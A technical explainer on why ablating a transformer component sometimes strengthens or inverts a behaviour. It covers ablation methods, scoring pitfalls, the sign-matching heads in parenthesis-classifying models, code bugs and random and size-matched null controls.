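# When ablating a model component reverses a behavior instead of erasing it

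## What ablation does, and three results that are called a reversal

Ablation is a standard experiment in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A researcher picks one component of a network, replaces its output or attention pattern with an uninformative value while the network processes an input, and measures how some behavior changes. If the component contributed to the behavior, the behavior should weaken or vanish. Sometimes it grows stronger instead, or the network starts giving the opposite answer. In their practical guide *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) mention attention heads that consistently lower performance, so that disrupting them raises it. They say that these heads make it harder to judge an analysis and that this problem is unsolved.

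What a result of this kind means depends on what the researcher put in the component's place and on how the score works.

### The parts of the network

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. This running vector is called the residual stream. Components read from it and add to it, so the final vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the components added.

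Attention heads move information from one token to another. In the standard formula, which Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, set out, a single head computes

$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) V\, W^O$$

The softmax term is the head's attention pattern. It compares queries (Q) with keys (K) and gives each position a set of weights, adding up to 1, over the tokens it can attend to. The values (V) hold the information the head can read from each of those tokens. The head averages the values using these weights, and the matrix W^O turns that average into the output, the vector the head adds to the residual stream. A researcher can alter the pattern without changing the values, or replace the whole output.

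The other components are MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each token separately and consist of neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, and adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by that number.

At the end, the network converts the residual stream into logits, one raw score for every possible next token. The logit difference is the logit of one answer minus the logit of a competing answer. For the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". At zero, the model favors neither name. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this score to most others because it follows the network's additive structure. Up to a final rescaling step, whatever a component adds to the stream adds some amount to the logit difference. A component can also act indirectly, by changing what later components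 read.

### What each ablation removes

Several of the methods below need a reference distribution, the set of inputs from which the researcher takes averages or borrowed activations.

| Method | Replacement value | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros instead of the component's output | Everything the component wrote, including the part that never varies | Only the other components |
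| Mean ablation of an output | The component's average output over the reference distribution | Whatever varies across the reference distribution | Whatever is constant across it |
| Uniform-attention ablation | Equal weight on every token the head may look at | The head's choice of where to look | The values and the output matrix |
| Mean-pattern ablation | The head's average pattern over the reference distribution | Departures from the head's usual pattern | The usual pattern, the values and the output matrix |
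| Resample ablation | The component's activation on another, randomly drawn input | Information about the present input | Constant content, plus information about the other input |
| Activation patching | The activation from a run on a chosen, matched input | What differs between the two inputs | Everything the two inputs share |

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference distribution. If every reference sentence ends just before a person's name, the average output still indicates that a name comes next, but no longer which name. Zero ablation removes both pieces of information, and zero is seldom the value at which a component favors neither answer.

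Mean and resample ablation can also give different results from each other in a nonlinear network. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes mean ablation as inserting the average activation, and resample ablation as inserting many real activations and averaging their effects. If a neuron's activation is either 0 or 10, mean ablation sets it to a value near 5, which it may never take otherwise.

Despite their names, the two pattern ablations don't stop a head from writing output. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used both on small transformers that classify strings of parentheses. Suppose a head can attend to three tokens, whose values would move the logit difference by +6, 0 and −3. If it normally attends only to the first, it contributes +6. Under uniform attention it contributes the average, +1, and under zero ablation it contributes nothing.

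Activation patching needs two runs. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one component's activation with the saved one, and checks whether the logits move from "Rome" toward "Paris". Both prompts have the same language, grammar and request for a location, so the patch doesn't change those. Many authors also call this procedure "resample ablation". The terms are worth separating because resampling from a random input is meant to remove information, while patching from a matched input supplies a specific alternative.

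*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls an ablation total if the replacement value is independent of the current input, as in zero, mean and resample ablation of an output. Patching from a matched input is only partial ablation, because the matched input is chosen to resemble the current one, so the replacement value may contain information about it.

The name a paper gives its ablation does not establish which of these interventions the experimenters ran. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes zeroing the contribution of a head's values while leaving its queries, keys and softmax unchanged. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses "zero ablation" for setting a head's attention scores to minus infinity and "mean ablation" for setting them to their mean value. Both interventions act before the softmax, which produces uniform attention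 when all the scores are the same finite number. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways of removing a head's output. A full ablation lets later heads change where they attend, while a pattern-preserving ablation keeps the attention patterns from the intact run.

### Five outcomes

Let M be the score for the behavior, for instance the average logit difference, set up so that a higher number means more of the behavior. The effect of an ablation is then

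**effect = M(intact) − M(ablated)**

A positive effect means that the component supported the behavior. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure contributions in this direction. Li and Janson subtract the intact score from the ablated one, but their score is a loss, which rises as performance gets worse, so a positive number still means that the ablation hurt performance. Others report the change in accuracy, so a negative number means that the ablation hurt. Misreading the sign convention can by itself make a result look like a reversal when it isn't one.

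Suppose the intact model has an average logit difference of +2.

| Outcome | M(ablated) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No change | +2 | 0 |
| Erasure to the neutral point | 0 | +2 |
| Unexpected increase | +3.5 | −1.5 |
| Inversion | −1 | +3 |
| Method disagreement | +3 with zeros, +1 with the mean | −1 and +1 |

People use "reversal" for any of the last three rows, although the arithmetic differs. An unexpected increase has a negative effect. An inversion has a positive effect larger than the intact score, so the component appears to account for more than all of the behavior. A method disagreement is a difference between the results of two experiments, and someone who had tried only zero ablation would have reported an unexpected increase.

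Different ablation methods sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares zero ablation and mean ablation of the same five heads in Llama-3.1-8B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score fell by 40.6 with zero ablation and by 36.3 with mean ablation. The gap between the two is smaller than the spread between random samples of the test set.

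In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed heads that their analysis had tied to reasoning in a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, unexpectedly rose from 40.0 to 53.3. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, ablating reasoning heads lowered the score from 30.0 to 26.6. The larger model's gain is hard to attribute to the reasoning heads in particular, because zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions also raised its score, to 50.0.

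An inversion can be just as ambiguous. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports experiments on how much models benefit from having seen a random block of tokens once before. In one model, mean-ablating a set of heads removed 108.5 percent of that benefit, taking the score past its neutral point. The same ablation raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct next token by a factor of about 120. With that much general damage, the extra 8.5 percent is weak evidence of any effect specific to repetition.

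Accuracy needs more care to interpret than the logit difference. On a two-way task with equally many examples of each class, a model with no relevant information scores about 50 percent. A score of 20 percent on a test large enough to rule out luck is an inversion, because the model still separates the classes but usually gives them the wrong labels.

A score of 50 percent can also hide an inversion. Suppose the model judges statements true or false, with a logit difference of +2 for the correct answer on every statement, and the ablation adds 4 to the logit of "false" whatever the input. The difference rises to +6 on false statements and falls to −2 on true ones, so the model now gets every true statement wrong. Accuracy falls from 100 to 50 percent, which looks like erasure, while the average logit difference is unchanged at +2. The inversion is visible only when each class is scored separately.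 Ahmad and colleagues guard against this in their true/false task by counting a neuron as a carrier of the verdict only if its contribution is reliably positive on both classes.

### Two readings of a reversal

One reading is that the result shows how the intact network works. On this reading, if ablation unexpectedly increases a behavior, the component normally suppresses it. Inversions need a slightly different explanation. If contributions simply add, a fall from +2 to −1 means that the component contributed +3 and the rest of the network −1. The other components together suppress the behavior, and the ablated component had been outweighing them.

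The competing reading is that the replacement causes the reversal. A network learns to handle the internal states that its inputs produce, and an ablation can create an off-distribution activation, meaning an internal value or combination of values that the network does not produce on ordinary inputs. The output may then not reflect any mechanism that the model normally uses. Li and Janson describe the same contrast as one between deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that later computation needed, while spoofing inserts information that either makes the model treat the input as a different one or gives later components conflicting signals unlike anything they met in training. In the Colosseum example, a patched component signals Paris while others still signal Rome.

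*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common intervention methods all pushed activations away from their natural distribution. Some of this displacement is harmless because later layers ignore it. In the cases the paper calls pernicious, the displacement activates hidden pathways, and constructed examples show that the output can then appear to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

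Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such pathways into four pretrained language models. The pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt, but interventions could produce the expected answer through them. In the version that was hardest to detect, each of 128 neurons stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unnatural, so checking one neuron at a time would find nothing wrong. It is less clear how often this happens in models that haven't been altered this way. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range, but that check largely misses unnatural combinations. The experiments also used patching and related techniques, most of which aim for a particular answer, so the rates do not carry over directly to zero or mean ablation.

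Both readings can be true of one result. A head might hold a behavior back by half a logit, while zeroing it also disturbs later layers and adds another full logit. The measured effect of −1.5 logits would then have the right sign but three times the right size, so it would support the claim that the head opposes the behavior but not a claim about how strongly. Grant and colleagues argue similarly that, in general, whether displaced activations do harm depends on the claim the experiment is supposed to support.

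The phrase "out of distribution" causes some confusion because authors use it for two different things. Grant and colleagues apply it to internal activations, while Li and colleagues apply it to shifted inputs, meaning test strings unlike any in the training data. An intact model can process shifted inputs, and an ablation can force an unusual internal state while the model reads an ordinary sentence. When an experiment ablates heads and also tests on shifted inputs, evidence that the inputs were unusual does not show that the replacement values were, or vice versa.

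## Attention heads that predict a rule and hold it back

Li and colleagues found a reversal in a task simple enough to check by hand. They trained 270 small transformers and showed that certain attention heads are a good sign that a model follows a particular rule on unfamiliar inputs. When they ablated the attention patterns, models with one type of head followed the rule less often, as expected, but models with another type unexpectedly followed it more often. The project began with a 2024 workshop paper, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, in which Kaufmann, Li and colleagues used the same kind of task to argue that causal intervention is not the only basis for explaining a model's behavior.

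### Two rules that fit the same training data

Each model reads a string of parentheses and labels it True or False. The depth at a position is the number of opening parentheses up to that point minus the number of closing ones. Under the counting rule, a string is True if its final depth is 0, meaning it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that the depth never fall below 0, so every closing parenthesis matches an earlier opening one.

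Half of the training strings satisfy both rules and have the label True. The other half satisfy neither and have the label False. A model can therefore reach perfect accuracy on familiar inputs, meaning new strings of these same two kinds, by learning either rule. To find out which one a model learned, Li and colleagues tested it on 1,000 shifted inputs that satisfy the counting rule but break the nesting rule. A short example is `())(()`:

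| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parenthesis | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The string has three opening and three closing parentheses, so it is True under the counting rule. It is False under the nesting rule because the second closing parenthesis, at position 3, comes after only one opening parenthesis and lowers the depth to −1.

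Every shifted string has this property. A model that perfectly follows the nesting rule labels all of them False, and a model that follows the counting rule labels all of them True. The accuracy that Li and colleagues report on shifted inputs is therefore the share of these strings that a model labels False, so "nesting score" is a clearer name for it.

The 270 models have one to three layers and two or four heads per layer. They also differ in random seeds and in weight decay, a training penalty that keeps a network's weights small. All of them reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar strings, but they behaved very differently from one another on the shifted strings. Sixty-six models had a nesting score of 0, and 61 of those had a single layer. Twelve other one-layer models scored about 55 percent by labeling a shifted string True if it began with an opening parenthesis. Two-layer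 models clustered near 90 percent, and three-layer models varied widely. Only three models labeled every shifted string False, so nearly all the models described as following the nesting rule follow it only approximately.

### Violation-detecting and sign-matching heads

The models produce their label at a special token that marks the end of the string, so Li and colleagues examined how much each head attends from that token to every parenthesis. They call a parenthesis a violation token if the depth there is below 0. In `())(()`, only the third parenthesis is a violation token.

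A head tracks violations on a string if it gives every violation token more attention than every other parenthesis, or gives every violation token less. A head counts as hierarchical if it does this on at least 80 percent of the strings that contain both kinds of token. Nearly all hierarchical heads are one of two types. A violation-detecting head always gives more attention to the violation tokens. A sign-matching head does so only when the string ends at a depth below 0, and otherwise gives more attention to all the other tokens.

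| String | Kind of input | Final depth | Violation-detecting head favors | Sign-matching head favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `())` | Familiar, False | −1 | Position 3 | Position 3 |
| `())((` | Familiar, False | 1 | Position 3 | Positions 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| `())(()` | Shifted | 0 | Position 3 | Positions 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |

All shifted strings end at depth 0. On these strings, a sign-matching head always favors the parentheses that obey the nesting rule, and the two types of head do exactly opposite things.

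Sign-matching heads are much more common than violation-detecting heads. Among models with a hierarchical head on familiar strings, 81 percent had only sign-matching heads, 9 percent had only violation-detecting heads, 8 percent had both and 2 percent had neither. Some heads changed type when the inputs changed. About 77 percent of the heads that were hierarchical on familiar strings were still hierarchical on shifted ones. A quarter of the sign-matching heads consistently favored violations on shifted strings, while no violation-detecting head switched the other way.

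### How well the heads predict the rule

Li and colleagues used their observation to predict that a model would have a nesting score above 50 percent if it had at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings. They tested this on the 180 models with two or three layers, since no one-layer model had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule. Of the models the test flagged, 96 percent leaned toward nesting (precision 0.96), but the test missed about a third of all the models that did (recall 0.68).

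The misses are unsurprising because a transformer can check nesting without any special attention pattern, as earlier theoretical work has shown. For example, a head in the first layer can spread its attention evenly and read +1 from each opening parenthesis and −1 from each closing one, so that its average at every position has the same sign as the depth there. An MLP can then flag negative averages, and a second head with evenly spread attention can collect the flags at the end of the string. A model built this way would follow the nesting rule without a hierarchical head.

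Some of the precision comes from the training settings, which can be known without examining attention. For example, all two-layer models with the strongest weight decay learned the nesting rule, so finding a hierarchical head in one of them adds no information about which rule it learned. The heads are more informative where the training settings did not determine the rule. In each of those settings, the median nesting score of models without a hierarchical head was no higher than the bottom quartile of scores for models with one.

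### What happened when the patterns were flattened

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues applied uniform-attention ablation to every head at once because models differ in how many hierarchical heads they have. Ablating only those heads would have changed two heads in one model and none in another.

They then grouped the models by the type of head they had on shifted strings and compared each model's nesting score before and after the ablation. The ablation lowered scores in models with violation-detecting heads and raised them in models with sign-matching heads. Both types predict the nesting rule about equally well, so these opposite effects could not have been predicted from the correlation. Li and colleagues conclude that violation-detecting attention supports the rule and that sign-matching attention suppresses it.

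The same ablation had very little effect on familiar strings, lowering accuracy by about half a percentage point on average. The largest change for any group of models was 77 strings in 1,000. Across models, the effect on familiar strings correlated only weakly with the effect on shifted ones (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup circuits that compensate for the lost patterns on familiar strings but become unreliable on shifted ones. They infer that an ablation with no effect is only weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

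The difference could also have a simpler cause. Familiar strings never require a check of the nesting, because the final depth alone determines the label. A head that attends evenly and reads +1 and −1 from the two kinds of parenthesis has enough information for this, since its average is 0 exactly when the counts match. Uniform attention may therefore preserve the computation that familiar strings need while changing the one that decides the shifted strings. If so, the small drop on familiar strings doesn't show that the ablation left the nesting computation intact.

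Two repeats support the basic result. In the first, Li and colleagues used mean-pattern ablation, and the two groups again moved in opposite directions. In the second, they ablated one head at a time. This matters because flattening every head shows only that models with a sign-matching head improve, and some other head in those models could have been responsible. The single-head effects were smaller but had the same signs. For each model, the paper plots the head with the largest effect in either direction, which overstates the typical head's effect but would not by itself make one type of head raise the score and the other lower it.

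### Does the increase show suppression?

The result depends on which inputs the researchers use to classify the heads. The increase appears when they classify heads by their behavior on shifted strings. When they classify the same models' heads on familiar strings, ablation tends to lower the nesting score for both types. The precision of 0.96, however, comes from the familiar-string classification. Finding a sign-matching head on familiar strings is therefore evidence that the model follows the nesting rule, but not that ablating the head would strengthen that behavior.

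The heads that change type probably account for part of this. A quarter of the heads that look sign-matching on familiar strings favor violations on shifted ones, where ablating them should lower the model's score. A model that already scores 90 percent can gain at most 10 points but lose up to 90, so a minority of large losses could outweigh a majority of small gains. However, the gap between prediction and cause remains when heads are classified on shifted strings instead. Hierarchical heads identified this way also predict the nesting rule, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.53.

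A more serious limitation is that both replacement patterns, the uniform and the average, were constant, so they did not depend on where the violations were in the current string. Replacing a violation-detecting head's pattern with either one will usually move attention away from the violation tokens, while replacing a sign-matching head's pattern will usually move attention toward them. This difference alone could produce opposite results for the two kinds of head.

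Suppose that attending to a violation token raises the logit of the label False and that attending to any other parenthesis has no effect on it. Suppose also that full attention to the violation in `())(()` raises this logit by 6. This example ignores the special tokens at the start and end of the string.

| Head | Attention to the violation | Contribution to False | After uniform attention | Change |
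|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation-detecting | 80% | +4.8 | +1 | −3.8 |
| Sign-matching | 2% | +0.12 | +1 | +0.88 |

In this example, the sign-matching head contributes a little evidence for False, and contributes more when its attention is made uniform. It never pushes the model toward True. Zero ablation would remove the 0.12 and slightly weaken the nesting behavior, so the two ablations would have effects of opposite sign. The head would then suppress the rule only in comparison with a head that spreads its attention evenly.

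It is unclear whether the trained models work like this. The mean-pattern repeat cannot settle the question, because an average pattern shares the feature that makes the comparison ambiguous. Li and colleagues report no resample ablation or activation patching. They have good evidence that sign-matching patterns give lower nesting scores than constant patterns do, but much weaker evidence that these heads actively oppose the rule.

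The nesting score is another reason for caution, because the correct label for every shifted string is False. Anything that makes a model more likely to answer False raises the score, even if it has nothing to do with nesting. Suppose the logit for True exceeds the logit for False by 5 on properly nested strings and by 1 on shifted strings. An ablation that adds 2 to the False logit on every string would reduce these margins to 3 and −1. Accuracy on familiar inputs would not fall, but the nesting score would rise from 0 to 100 percent.

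This possibility is plausible. The models tended to label shifted strings False early in training, before they had learned much about nesting. Li and colleagues think this happened because the False training examples, which are random strings, are much more varied than the True ones. An ablation that made strings look less like the True examples might have a similar effect. But a general push toward False can't explain the whole result, since the same ablation lowered the score of models with violation-detecting heads.

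A difference in starting scores could explain why ablation moved the two groups in opposite directions. If models with sign-matching heads began with lower nesting scores than models with violation-detecting heads, an ablation that moved every score toward a middle value would raise the first group's scores and lower the second's. The paper plots each model's score before and after ablation and reports that the head types correlate about equally strongly with the nesting rule. That makes a large difference in starting scores less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the paper gives no average starting score for each group and no comparison limited to models that started at similar levels. That comparison would need no new training or ablations.

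### How a head can predict a rule without supporting it

The correlation compares different models, while the ablation compares a model with an altered copy of itself, so the two can easily give opposite results. For example, some models might learn to compute depth at every position, score 85 percent on nesting, and develop sign-matching heads as a by-product of the depth information. Models that never learn to compute depth might score 20 percent and have no such heads. Across all the models, a sign-matching head would then strongly predict the nesting rule, even if flattening the head raised a model's score from 85 to 90 percent.

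Li and colleagues offer two conjectures about sign-matching heads. The first is that the heads are a by-product of learning the nesting rule, or a "spandrel", to use the term from evolutionary biology. The second is that they do something useful on familiar strings but malfunction on shifted ones.

The definition of a sign-matching head suggests one way such a malfunction could happen. A properly nested string has no violation tokens, so all of the head's attention to parentheses goes to tokens that obey the rule. A shifted string also has a final depth of 0, and the head again attends more to the tokens that obey the rule, so its output may look much like its output on a True string. This might do little harm on familiar strings, where the final depth is always enough to identify a False string.

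They reject a third possibility, that the heads are leftovers from an early stage of training. The one-layer models' first-parenthesis shortcut does look like a leftover, since it lasted to the end of training only in models without weight decay. But sign-matching heads were more common in models with weight decay, where one would expect useless leftovers to be less common. This evidence doesn't distinguish between the two remaining conjectures.

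A second task in the same paper shows no reversal. Li and colleagues analyzed 79 language models, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters, that turn English statements into yes/no questions. The training sentences fit two rules: moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, or moving the main clause's auxiliary there. The rules produce different questions from a sentence such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." The first gives a question that begins with "Doesn't," while the second gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

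In 59 of the 79 models, at least one head in the first three layers consistently attended to the main auxiliary. Having such a head predicted the main-clause rule with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. Ablating these heads changed almost nothing:

| Ablation | Average change in use of the main-clause rule on shifted sentences | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pattern | +0.002 | −0.004 to +0.009 |
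| Uniform attention | −0.007 | −0.020 to +0.004 |

All 59 models also kept their perfect accuracy on familiar sentences. The paper's introduction describes these tests as confirming that the heads implement the rule, but effects this close to zero can't support that. They fit the more cautious reading in the appendix, that the heads predict the rule but the models can apply it without them. The appendix also presents the reversal in the parenthesis models only as proof that a head can predict a rule while its ablation strengthens the rule. It does not establish how often this happens in other networks.

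Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a related gap with a different kind of evidence. Their transformers have two layers with one head each and predict the next symbol in strings with 20 or more types of bracket. To choose the right closing bracket, a model must find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. A probe, a simple readout trained on a network's internal activations, could partly recover the nesting depth from the residual stream. In the main model, its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth.

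Removing the depth direction from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy on harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart by 0.967, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.014 for blocking a randomly chosen connection.

The models do use the information that the probes found, at least when computing attention. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, the share of attention going to the matching bracket fell by between 0.78 and 0.89. Removing the directions from the residual stream had little effect, possibly because the team had trained the probes on the output of the final layer, which is computed after the attention.

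Features that predict a model's behavior sometimes also help cause it. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether language models would answer correctly on shifted inputs, in tasks that included recalling facts and following instructions. The most reliable predictors were features with a distinctive causal role in the model's behavior. Those features predicted whether particular outputs would be correct, while Li and colleagues were predicting which of two rules a whole model had learned. A by-product of learning a rule can indicate which rule a model learned, even if changing that by-product would reveal little about how the model produces any one answer.

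## First checks: the code, the score and the damage any disturbance would do

A reversed effect can come from a bug, from how the score works, from damage that any disturbance would cause, or from a default answer that the damaged model falls back on. Checking for all of these takes little time and compute, and can be done before looking for a mechanism. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) ran such checks on GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, in about 200 seconds without a graphics processor.

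### Did the code ablate the intended component?

In GPT-2 small, each of the twelve heads in a layer computes 64 numbers per token, and the code joins them into one vector of 768. Zeroing a head's slice of 64 in this vector removes that head. The output projection, the matrix W^O in the formula for a head, then turns the vector into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. Each of these numbers can contain contributions from all twelve heads, so zeroing a slice of 64 after the projection doesn't remove any one head.

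This mistake can reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose head A outputs 2, head B outputs 3, and the projection turns them into two channels, A − B and A + B. Suppose also that the logit difference equals the first channel.

| Intervention | First channel | Second channel | Effect on the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 5 | |
| Zero head A before the projection | −3 | 3 | +2 |
| Zero the first channel after the projection | 0 | 5 | −1 |

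Head A supports the behavior, but the misplaced ablation gives an unexpected increase.

Huang found this error in existing code and compared its results with those of a corrected version. In the copying task, the model reads four words, then the first three again, and should predict the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and they had none of their five largest-effect heads in common. The same was true in DistilGPT2, a smaller model (r = 0.001). Huang doesn't report how many heads changed sign, but effects this unrelated to the correct ones are no evidence of whether a head helps or hinders copying.

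Intervening on the input to the projection fixes this. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) makes the replacement there for mean ablation too. Code that acts after the projection is fine for ablating a whole attention layer, since the heads don't need to be separated. Uniform-attention ablation avoids the problem because each head has its own attention pattern.

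Huang's code includes automatic tests to check that the intervention zeroes only the requested head's slice and that removing the intervention restores the original output. Another useful check is to replace a component's activation with itself, which should leave every prediction unchanged.

### Can the score show the effect?

GPT-2 small got 99.5 percent of Huang's copying examples right and none in a second task, simple addition. An ablation can't lower an accuracy of zero and can barely raise one of 99.5 percent, so the starting accuracy largely determines whether any visible change is an increase or a decrease.

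Accuracy can also exaggerate a small change, as with the nesting score of the parenthesis classifiers. It can hide a large change too, since if the logit difference is +5 on every question, an ablation that subtracts 4.9 from it leaves accuracy at 100 percent.

Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer. It averaged −0.83 nats on copying and −7.44 on addition (typical probabilities of about 44 percent and 0.06 percent), so both scores can rise or fall.

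Log-probability depends on every token the model could have produced, so if an ablation lowers the logits of irrelevant tokens, the correct answer becomes more probable even though its lead over the main competitor is unchanged. The logit difference ignores such changes, but you have to choose a sensible competing answer. Both scores also respond to changes in the model's overall confidence. The choice between them matters for activation patching too.

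Two scores can move in opposite directions after the same ablation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) reports an example in MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba layers, which scan an image patch by patch. Ablating one of its attention blocks lowered accuracy by 0.23 percentage points but raised the average log-probability of the correct class. Someone who looked only at log-probability would have reported an unexpected increase.

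Kousar and Zia resolved this by measuring the rank of the correct class among the 1,000 classes, which stays the same when an ablation only scales all the logits up or down. The rank got slightly worse, so the model had become more confident without becoming better at telling classes apart. The intact model is underconfident, with an average confidence of 61 percent and an accuracy of 82 percent, so its confidence had plenty of room to rise. When a reversal appears in log-probability but not in rank or accuracy, a change in confidence is the most likely explanation.

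### Would ablating other heads do the same?

The usual control is to ablate randomly chosen heads and see how often this has an effect as large as the one observed. A stricter, layer-matched control randomly picks the same number of heads from each layer as the original set has, because some layers are more sensitive than others.

Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying examples and measured them again on 100 new ones. The new examples matter because the most extreme of 144 effects will look large partly by chance. Huang then drew 1,000 control sets of each kind.

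| Heads | Average effect (nats) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
| Five random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (5th to 95th percentile) |
| Five layer-matched heads | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (5th to 95th percentile) |

No control set matched the selected heads. The controls needed no extra runs because each figure is an average of effects that Huang had already measured by ablating one head at a time.

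For a reversed effect, the lower end of each range in the table matters most. One random set in twenty had an average effect of −0.033 or below, so removing its heads improved copying. A candidate set with an effect of −0.03 would therefore be unremarkable among the random sets, although it would stand out among the layer-matched ones. Huang calculates p-values from the number of control sets with effects at least as large as the observed one. For a reversal, the relevant sets are those with effects at least as negative as the observed one, or at least as far from zero in either direction if nobody had predicted the sign.

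A single random set is not enough as a control, because the effect can vary widely from one set to another. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, forced sets of 100 heads in a vision-language model to attend to one part of an image and measured how far the answer moved toward what was shown there. Individual layer-matched random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, yet two earlier studies had each used only one random set. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) reports a similar spread for ablation. Removing 140 random channels from an image model changed its internal response to a visual illusion by between −28 and +21 percent, depending on the channels removed.

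Ablating selected heads can do more damage than ablating random ones without the effect being specific to one behavior. Ablating Huang's five heads also lowered the log-probability of correct sums, by about 0.27 nats. The extra harm to copying was 0.139 nats, only weak evidence of specificity (p = 0.078). In a larger repeat, it shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The heads that Huang selected in DistilGPT2 did pass this test. A reversal needs the same comparison, because an ablation that improves several unrelated tasks probably hasn't removed a suppressor of one particular behavior.

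### Size-matched nulls

Random heads may write much more or much less to the residual stream than the head under study, so a difference between the effects of ablating them may only reflect the size of the disturbance. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) controls for this in a language model by removing randomly chosen features until their combined size matches that of the features of interest. Kousar and Zia keep both the size and the location of the disturbance fixed.

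Mean ablation of a block with output x and average output x̄ is the same as adding the perturbation Δ = x̄ − x to the residual stream. Kousar and Zia compare it with two size-matched nulls:

- The **shuffled null** adds the numbers in Δ after moving them to different channels, using the same rearrangement for every image and token.
- The **sign-flip null** leaves each number in its channel but reverses the sign of about half of them, chosen at random.

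If Δ is (3, −4, 0), a shuffled version is (0, 3, −4) and a sign-flipped version is (−3, −4, 0). All three have length 5, but only the original removes what the block computed. The sign-flip null still matches Δ in about half of the channels, so Kousar and Zia use it only as a check on the shuffled null.

The content effect of a block, in percentage points, is

$$C = A_{\text{null}} - A_{\text{real}}$$

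A is the percentage of images that the model classifies correctly under each intervention. For the null, A is an average over ten shuffles. C is the effect of the real ablation minus the effect of the null, so it is positive when losing the block's content does more damage than an arbitrary disturbance of the same size.

Kousar and Zia ran this test on three sizes of MambaVision and two attention-only classifiers, Swin-T and DeiT-Small, using 50,000 images. The table counts only content effects that remained significant after correcting for the number of blocks.

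| Model | Average damage per block (points) | Average content effect (points) | Blocks where the real ablation was worse | Blocks where the null was worse | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | −0.016 | 1 of 12 | 0 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | −0.010 | 1 of 12 | 1 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | +0.037 | 1 of 15 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +0.071 | 6 of 12 | 2 | 0.24 |
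| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | −0.108 | 5 of 12 | 2 | 0.91 |

In MambaVision-T, the nulls reproduced nearly all the damage. Ablating the block with the largest effect lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, which would normally make it the most important block in the model, but its shuffled null lowered accuracy by 1.29 points. The network is fragile at that position, and the ablation gives no evidence about what the block computes.

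The method does detect content when it is present. Ablating DeiT-Small's second attention layer lowered performance by 9.66 points, compared with 5.44 for its null, so the content effect was 4.22. In Swin-T, the largest positive content effect was 1.0.

Absolute content effects make MambaVision look more different from the other models than it is, because a block that costs 0.1 points can't have a content effect of 1 point. The content share corrects for this:

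$$R^2 = \frac{\text{sum of } (C^2 - v) \text{ over all blocks}}{\text{sum of } d^2 \text{ over all blocks}}$$

Here d is the damage from the real ablation and v is the sampling variance of C. Blocks with negative C² − v count as zero in the upper sum. By this measure, MambaVision is similar to Swin-T and far below DeiT-Small.

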